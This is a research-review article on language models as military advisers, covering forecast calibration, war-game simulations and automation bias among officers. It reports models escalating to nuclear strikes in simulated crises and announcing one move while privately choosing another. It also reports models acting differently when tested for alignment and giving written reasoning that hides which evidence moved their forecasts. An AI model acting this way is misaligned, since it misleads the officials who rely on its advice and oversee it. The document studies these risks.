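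In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October figures were 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second among all models for the share of facts it gets right, although its rate is the highest of these four.

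These differences matter for the president's page because a draft assessment contains many small facts, such as the range of a missile or the date of the last software changeover. A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know one of these facts would leave the gap visible instead of filling it with a plausible guess. The test measures recall of facts, so it can't show which model gives better probabilities for future events.

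### How the wording of evidence moves a forecast

Staff usually give a model reports, and the phrasing of those reports affects the probabilities it states. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of an everyday scene and a claim about it, and asked for the claim's probability before and after one new piece of information. The new sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, which included models from 2026, the second wording moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less than the first.

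Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, and Jhang doesn't claim to know the right amount. But intelligence reports often come to omit their sources as people pass them on. If "a contact says the neighbour has ordered radar parts" becomes "the neighbour has ordered radar parts", a model that reads the second version may give the outage a higher probability without any new evidence.

False reports can have a much larger effect. Sarfati and colleagues added one invented article to the material for each of 489 questions. In 81 per cent of cases, Eternis-Forecaster's forecast shifted and its written reasoning openly cited the invented article, so an analyst could have seen where the change came from. The source of a change was harder to see when the team removed genuine articles one at a time. In 23 per cent of the cases where a removal moved the forecast by more than five points, the written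 reasoning changed no more than it usually does between runs. A model's explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to which report its probability depends on.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models an answer to an exam question and asked how likely it was to be right. The models rated the same answer 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user, depending on how the team measured confidence. An officer who asks a model to confirm its earlier assessment may therefore get reassurance that has little to do with the evidence. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and leading models may behave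 differently.

### Why stated confidence is too high

One likely cause of poor calibration is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers have people rate answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these rating models tend to give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. In their own comparison, the six models were fairly well calibrated before assistant training. Afterwards, they answered 3.7 percentage points more questions correctly, but their calibration error rose by 13 points. Putting the question in a chat format added nearly three more points to the error.

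The comparison can't separate the effect of human ratings from that of the rest of the training, and ordinary test scoring probably contributes. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a one-in-five chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. Training for high scores on such tests therefore encourages guessing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and declining to answer would be better.

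The Brier score removes the incentive to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event has a 0.6 chance can expect a penalty of 0.24 for stating 0.6, but 0.33 for stating 0.9. Some developers now include the score in training.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of overconfidence inside two small models with about 3 billion parameters each. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced the wrong answer in the text with the right one. In some cases the model's confidence fell sharply when it should have risen. They compared the network's activity in the two versions and traced the inflated confidence to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 connections removed 74 to 79 per cent of its internal preference for high confidence numbers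 over low ones.

Largely the same components appeared across different sets of questions, which suggests that the pattern is general to these models rather than specific to one test. The finding is compatible with the other two explanations, since training could have produced the components. It may not hold for the leading models, which are far larger and were trained differently.

### Questions about an adversary

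None of these studies measured forecasts of an adversary's weakness. The results from football and public forecasting tournaments are encouraging mainly because forecasters there get many questions and clear answers, which a military staff would seldom have.

Suppose an advisory system gives windows of vulnerability a probability of 0.9 when the right figure is 0.7. Over ten such forecasts, it would still have a 38 per cent chance of being right at least eight times, and nobody would suspect a fault. It takes about 30 forecasts at the same level to tell 0.9 from 0.7 fairly reliably. A government might not consider that many windows in a generation, and by then it would have replaced the system several times. The staff could test the system on more common events, such as military exercises or missile tests, but its calibration there might not carry over, as Eternis-Forecaster's results on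 the Al Jazeera questions showed.

Some outcomes also remain secret. If the president does nothing, the neighbour won't announce whether its radars were off. The staff may count the forecast as correct because the signals later returned to normal, but that would also have happened if the crews had only been hiding. A record built from such cases could make the system look better calibrated than it is.

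Most tests use ordinary questions, such as "Will the network be down next week?" The president also needs answers to conditional questions, such as "If we attack next week, will the neighbour be able to retaliate?" Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

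Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead because, like the win rates of past wars, it may reflect only attacks that governments chose to make. Those attacks may have gone better than one in the president's situation would. The president needs to know what difference an attack would make, but nobody can observe the same week both with and without a war. Researchers at the institute are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This would let them measure how much accuracy the systems lose on causal questions, at least in a world with fixed rules.

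In the real case, an attack can destroy the evidence needed to check the estimate. If the president attacks on the third day, nobody will learn whether the network would have come back on the tenth, because the bombing will have disabled the radars. A quick victory would make the 85 per cent figure look justified even if the radars had been working all along.

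## What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers can run a language model through an invented crisis thousands of times, changing a single sentence between runs, to see whether it recommends attack more readily when told that time is short or that victory is likely. They can't tell from this whether the advice is right, because an invented war has no real outcome to compare it with.

### How researchers build a simulated crisis

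Many later studies build on a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. Eight copies of one model each played a country with its own history and aims. The game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy read a summary of events and chose from a list of 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another language model worked out the consequences and wrote the next day's summary. The researchers gave each action an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. They ran each game ten times because a model's answers vary.

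All five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated early, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis between the United States and China to models and national security experts. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and changing the description of the opponents made little meaningful difference to their choices.

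Other researchers describe a crisis in a paragraph, ask the model for a single recommendation, and vary one detail at a time. This is less realistic than a long game, but it makes it much easier to tell which detail changed the answer.

### What happens under a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed recent game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

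Nine games had no stated time limit and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. Under a deadline it won six of eight. On a scale where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks all-out nuclear war, the median of GPT-5.2's highest actions rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude's median stayed at about 850 in both conditions, so a deadline doesn't affect every model the same way.

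Two of GPT-5.2's deadline games ended in all-out nuclear war only because the accident rule raised its choices from 725 and 950. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the stories may explain some of the change. The number of games is also small. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a much simpler experiment that avoids both problems. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. From best to worst, the possible results for a player were attacking a rival that did nothing, peace, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game could last up to ten rounds, but only some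 of the players knew this.

When the models didn't know how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in war. When they knew, all 80 games did, and 60 of those wars began in the first round. Claude Sonnet attacked in every game when it knew the length and in none when it didn't. Several models wrote that both sides would attack in the tenth and last round because there would be no future peace to protect. Neither side would therefore gain from restraint in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applied to each earlier round, back to the first.

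That reasoning is correct for a game with those rules. The president's ten-day window is different because the neighbour and the consequences will still be there on the eleventh day. But if staff tell a model that the tenth day is the last chance to act, they make the crisis look more like a final round than it is.

Letting the players message each other cut the share of wars to 42.5 per cent. Some players used the channel to promise restraint, and one GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce an attack a round in advance. A president trying to exploit a secret weakness can't make that kind of promise.

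### What happens when victory looks likely

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) separately tested the effects of the stated odds of victory and a closing window of opportunity. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored descriptions of five possible interventions from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Seven details each had two possible values, making 128 versions of each story. Running each version 100 times produced 64,000 answers, with an average score of 35.

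| Change in the description | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
| Window "closing soon" instead of "stable for a year" | +1.1 |
| Heavy civilian deaths instead of light | −5.7 |
| Severe economic damage instead of modest | −6.5 |
| Heavy military deaths instead of light | −7.6 |
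| Universal condemnation abroad instead of limited | −8.9 |

The chance of victory had about 20 times as large an effect as the closing window, and the window's effect was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The window added slightly more when victory was likely (1.9 points) than when it was unlikely (0.3 points). It added 2.7 points in a story modelled on Iraq in 2003. The experiment's label for that story is "preemptive", although the attack in it is preventive.

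An adviser can reasonably favour a war more when it is likelier to succeed, but any error in the odds then carries over into the recommendation. If officers give the model an inflated chance of victory, it returns a stronger case for war, which can look like a second opinion although it contains no new information about the enemy. The small effect of the closing window looks reassuring by comparison, but it doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because these descriptions didn't say how much worse off the country would be once the window closed.

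Four other models answered one of the stories, about a great power that wants to regain control of a neighbour. GPT-4o's average score was only 2, and almost no factor changed it much. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, a closing window of opportunity raised the score by 19 points, while a high chance of victory lowered it by 8. Chupilkin suspects that this model had trouble with the scenario. A staff could not have predicted its reaction to a closing window from the other models' answers.

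### A rival that can't hit back

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to a pure window of opportunity. Nine models advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, on the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none. The prompt ruled out retaliation, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Alpha was losing in one version, level with Beta in another, and so far ahead in a third that it would win without a launch. Each model answered each version 30 times.

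| Model | Launches when losing | Launches when level | Launches when already winning | Already winning, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
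| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

Four of the nine models recommended a nuclear strike every time in English, even though Alpha had already won. The prompt encouraged this by describing the exercise as an academic game, stating that the model's leaders expected to win, and leaving out civilians and ethics. The result is therefore poor evidence of what these models would advise a real government, but it does show that some of them will recommend a nuclear strike when the scenario includes no downside to attacking.

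The Japanese results are harder to explain by the rules, which were the same in every language. To find the cause, Touchent kept the English prompt and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and in 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral consequences or the millions of lives at stake. Without an instruction about language, it had launched in 40 per cent of runs, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate. An officer could add that instruction to a prompt for convenience, without expecting it to affect the advice.

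### Losses, countries and repeated questions

A closing window is usually described as a potential loss, and people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five models for the same tendency. In each international crisis, the models could negotiate, match the rival's move or escalate. The three options were worth the same on average, and only the wording varied, presenting the stakes as something the country could either gain or lose.

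In a border dispute, the models chose to match the rival in 75 per cent of answers when the story was about losses and in 32 per cent when it was about gains. A maritime crisis produced a similar shift, but a trade dispute did not. The effect disappeared when two of the models received only the mathematics, with no story.

The models escalated in only 13 of 965 answers, though, and 12 of those came from a French version of the border dispute. Talk of losses shifted their answers from negotiating to standing firm, which is well short of attacking. This counts against the view that language models tend to choose war in any crisis. The models had a middle option, and no prompt told them to win.

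*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covers many more situations, with 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The deciding country varied between versions of the scenarios, and eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers.

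The country affected the nuclear share more than the added pressure did. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and a nuclear strike was possible clearly raised the share for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight of its models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion.

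Asking the same question again could also change the answer. In the benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Staff who ask only once may get either answer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee caution.

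### Simple changes that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter reran the 2024 game with Mistral 7B, a small model, to see whether ordinary users could restrain the model. They changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and added short instructions to the prompt.

Lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Having the model first write down how it would balance its aims against the risk of provoking an adversary cut the score by 28 per cent. Requiring it to write about de-escalation cut the score by 57 per cent and stopped nuclear attacks. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

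The paper concludes that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. Its experiment shows that a one-sentence instruction can change a model's recommendations a great deal, at least in one small model over ten runs per setting. But it measured only escalation, not whether a country achieved its aims or judged its rival correctly. A model told to consider de-escalation will naturally recommend more of it, including when the threat is real. A different instruction could also push the advice towards attack.

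### Whether models question what they are told

In all of Payne's games about a rising power and a declining one, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted and that the opportunity might not return. Payne counts this as support for theories about windows of opportunity. But the models got the idea from the scenario. Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", and treated this as a reason for bold action.

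The same thing could easily happen in an office. An officer writes in the prompt that the neighbour's weakness is temporary, the model repeats this in its assessment, and a more senior reader takes the assessment as confirmation.

Models also found weakness where there was none. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that its rival's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini made similar mistakes twice. In one case, it wrote that the rival's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but then forecast something milder.

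A model could write a warning about its own reasoning and still escalate. In another game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated sharply on the same turn. Under a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure could bias its assessment towards the worst case, and later in the same scenario it chose a large nuclear strike. Payne selected these examples, so they can't show how often warnings go unheeded. They do show that a sensible caveat in a model's text doesn't prove that its recommendation takes the caveat into account.

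Most of the other experiments gave the models little chance to object. *The Prompt War* accepted only a number, and in Touchent's game the absence of retaliation was a rule, so there was nothing to doubt. A real report that the neighbour can't retaliate is an estimate, but it may be stated as flatly as a rule. None of these experiments tested whether models notice the difference, which would require planting doubtful claims in the briefing and counting how often the model asked for evidence.

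### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand pieces of evidence

Suppose the president's staff simulate the attack 1,000 times. They state as facts in the prompt that the air-defence network is down and that the neighbour can't retaliate effectively. The model's other estimates happen to match those of the officers, who gave a 0.80 chance of exploiting the gap in time and a 0.70 chance of achieving the war aim. The attack will then succeed in about 560 runs. The usual formula gives a margin of error of three percentage points, so the staff could truthfully report success in 56 per cent of 1,000 simulations, plus or minus three points.

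The figure was 36 per cent when the outage and the retaliation were treated as uncertain, so the simulation's assumptions about them added 20 points. A million runs would shrink the margin of error to a tenth of a point, but the estimate would be just as wrong. The margin measures only the random variation between runs and leaves out any error in the model's assumptions about the neighbour.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error repetition can remove. They gave 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. Each error has two parts. One is shared by all of a model's answers to a question, and the other varies at random between runs. If A is the variance of the shared part across questions and B is the variance of the random part,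 the average of N runs has an error variance of

A + B/N

More runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from differences between runs. In the typical model, the part shared across runs made up 90.6 per cent of the total, so even an unlimited number of runs could remove less than a tenth of the variance. Averaging 30 answers reduced the size of the error by 1.7 per cent, whereas the error would have fallen by at least 74 per cent if the answers had been unbiased on each question.

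Statisticians express the same result as a number of independent answers:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of two answers. With ρ at 0.906, 30 runs and 1,000 runs are each equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. The exact figure would differ for a war game, since these were general-knowledge estimates from fairly small models. The formula would still apply, and the runs of a war game may share more assumptions because they all use the same prompt.

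When copies of a model discussed their answers for three rounds, the spread between the answers fell by 93 per cent, but the shared error barely changed. Changing the temperature altered the error of the average answer by about 1 per cent at most, so a low temperature may make a simulation look more certain without making it more accurate.

Repeating a run is still useful for learning what the model usually recommends, because with answers as unstable as those in the nuclear benchmark, a single run could be a fluke. Five or 50 runs would show the usual recommendation. The staff can learn more about the decision itself from runs that change the assumptions. If the attack succeeds only when the simulated neighbour can't retaliate, they still need to find out whether the real one could.

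### Why different models make the same mistakes

A staff might instead consult several models from different companies. This helps somewhat, but much less than the number of models suggests.

| Answers combined | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs of one model, numerical estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers, each from a different model, numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
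| 3 models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 9 models judging short texts | 0.39 | 2.2 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus. The three models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. All of them also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this probably overstates the difference. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasts of yes-or-no events, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong at once. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

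The last row of the table doesn't have this problem because its questions had settled answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always.

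In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. On 98 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the vote could not be used to identify which one.

Models most likely share errors because developers train them on much of the same text and refine them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more closely correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better models may not solve the problem. If published writing has exaggerated a neighbouring country's weakness for years, every model may have learned the exaggeration. Leaders could correct it with a satellite image or an intercepted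 order, but probably not by consulting more models.

### How far a game resembles advice to a staff

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games between models offer little insight into how real crises escalate. There are good reasons to agree. Payne's models never chose any of the eight concessions available, but they were playing to win and had little reason to concede. Touchent used the board-game setting because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this difference in an experiment in which 20 models decided whether to launch a war under two conditions.

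The fixed lists of actions are another limitation. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options in a sample of prompts, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, mostly proposing a mixture of the listed options or attaching conditions to one, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A multiple-choice test leaves out that kind of exchange, which an officer can have with an adviser. The models in these studies were also general-purpose versions, without the documents, tools and instructions that a defence ministry would add.

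Keay would use simulations to explore how a war might unfold, not to predict it. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, then runs each scenario hundreds of times. In his results, nuclear weapons tend to appear when a side is about to lose a regional conventional war, not when the state is collapsing. He adds that exercises with people pointed to the same conclusion, but this is weaker support than it sounds because he had given the model lessons from such exercises.

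The objection also has limits. In the nuclear benchmark, models made recommendations to a government rather than moves in a contest, and their answers still varied with the country and the run. Some military products also build wargaming into their advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, an American project that uses language models to draft operational plans and promises "automated wargaming of courses of action". Long games can also expose behaviour that a single question would miss. In Drinkall's 90 simulations, the civilian harm that three models accepted rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns.

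The rates of attack are the results least likely to apply to real crises, because they depend on the game's rules and on what counts as winning. The sensitivity to wording is more likely to carry over, because a real staff would also have to describe the crisis to the model in words. These experiments can't show which way a particular wording would push a particular system. Because the games are played between models, they also can't show whether officers and leaders would act on a system's output.

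*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) comes closer to real advisory work. It tested models on the 2026 war in the Middle East as it unfolded, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models reasoned well about military posture and material limits, and were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politics among several actors. Early on, they predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, a mistake similar to one made by the leaders who began the war. They described exhaustion and a fragile easing of tension only later.

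## How far officers follow machine advice

A system's recommendation to attack does harm only if someone acts on it. Studies of cockpits, hospitals and military control rooms have found that people sometimes follow machine advice when it is wrong and sometimes reject it when it is right.

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice when one could have known better. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The president's staff would make an error of commission if they accepted the forecast of a ten-day outage despite an intercepted order to finish the repairs in three days. If the system didn't flag radars that the neighbour had borrowed from an ally, and the staff overlooked them as a result, that would be an error of omission.

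Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when that advice is right. A general who distrusted the software might dismiss a correct alert that the neighbour's radars were working again.

Following a machine is often sensible. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer makes fewer mistakes. Researchers measuring automation bias therefore need a task in which they know when the advice is wrong and participants have a fair chance of noticing.

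### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

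After most answers, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers randomised whether the instructions described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They also randomised whether the recommendation was right.

When the adviser was an AI, people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch. They had a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

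The figure for the most knowledgeable group is the least certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve also includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows who changes their mind most readily, not necessarily who makes the most mistakes.

Many participants had good reason to want advice, since on average they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got all five right switched their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. A president who knows little about air defence is in a similar position to the participants who got none right.

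Participants switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more often than the human.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

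The measure of automation bias covered only the five easier pictures, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

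| Trials included | Cadets misled | Public misled |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Only those with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between people | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those with wrong advice after a right first answer (rough estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The AI was wrong in about half the trials, so counting only those trials roughly doubles the rates. The second row comes from a regression, a statistical model that also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

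Even that row includes people whose first answer was already wrong and was confirmed by the wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a review that recommends counting how often wrong advice overturns a right first answer. The third row gives an estimate of this, which assumes that first answers were as accurate as practice answers. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice answers right, and the public got 52 per cent. Time pressure may have made first answers less accurate, in which case the true rates would be higher.

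On this estimate, about one in ten cadets who had the right answer gave it up when the AI disagreed. That is much better than the public's result, but a military staff gets a lot of advice. If an officer independently had a 10 per cent chance of giving in to each wrong recommendation, the chance of giving in to at least one out of ten would be 65 per cent.

The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. The researchers counted a trial as aversion whenever the advice was correct and the participant didn't switch. That seems to include people whose first answer was correct and who had no reason to switch. If it didn't, the cadets would have rejected correct advice in 229 of the about 258 trials in which they received it. The figures therefore don't mean that people rejected correct advice almost half the time. Kahn and colleagues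 acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets. All West Point cadets learn about working with AI, and these cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on questions about AI. They were also more sceptical. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public was more likely to agree than disagree.

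But the two groups were not randomly assigned. West Point selects its cadets, the groups took the test three years apart, and only the cadets earned course credit for taking part. The regression also showed no link between a person's background in AI and the chance of being misled, which weakens the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The regression found no effect of practice scores either, but it could easily have missed one. Skilled people give more right answers that wrong advice could overturn, but they are probably less likely to abandon each one, so the two effects could cancel out. If skill was the main protection, a course on AI would help less than better knowledge of air defence.

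Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

### When the adviser is described as well tested

The cadets paid close attention to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The matched public sample switched about equally often for both descriptions. (The paper's summary table gives a higher overall switching rate for cadets, 14 per cent, so the comparison is safer to rely on than the levels.)

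Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since officers should rely more on a tool that has passed its tests. But the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more likely to be right than the other. The cadets couldn't have known this, so it was sensible for them to trust the description.

A simple calculation shows how much such a statement matters. Suppose an officer identifies 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, and an adviser whose errors are independent of the officer's disagrees. If the adviser really is right 90 per cent of the time, it will be right in 73 per cent of their disagreements, and the officer should switch. If it is right only half the time, as in the experiment, it will be right in 23 per cent of them, and switching will usually be wrong. The officer can't tell from the picture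 which case applies.

So heeding a system's stated reliability protects an officer only if the statement is true and covers the question at hand. The president's system might have passed extensive tests at detecting radar emissions. An officer who read "extensively tested" at the top of the page could then reasonably, but wrongly, trust its forecast of a ten-day outage, even though nobody had tested its outage forecasts.

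A study of drivers found that those who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems, including less capable ones. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a tool is right about radar vehicles every day, officers may therefore give less scrutiny to its rare forecasts that an adversary is briefly vulnerable.

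### What experienced officers trust

Cadets are about 22 and have never commanded troops in war. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed higher-ranking officers, most aged 36 to 55, who were studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. American generals and admirals come from this group.

Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI and rated their trust in it. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Average trust fell to 0.47 at the highest number of civilian deaths.

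These officers didn't trust AI indiscriminately, and they wanted people to keep some control. An advisory system can easily meet these conditions, because the president makes the final decision, so the system isn't autonomous, and its page doesn't kill anyone directly. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for carrying out strikes, and the page would reach them as intelligence even though it could lead to a strike.

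Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the survey asked about a technology the army was using in a war already under way. The officers said how much they trusted the technology but never had to accept or reject any advice. Lushenko expects similar attitudes at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with decisions such as how to deter an enemy or end a war.

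*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of Israeli forces published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to measuring behaviour by using a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 military participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. If caution grows with the harm at stake, officers might be most sceptical about advice to start a war.

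That aversion shrank when the system explained its recommendations, and the researchers say the explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But explanations don't always help people catch mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when they were shown visual explanations. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but they can also increase it.

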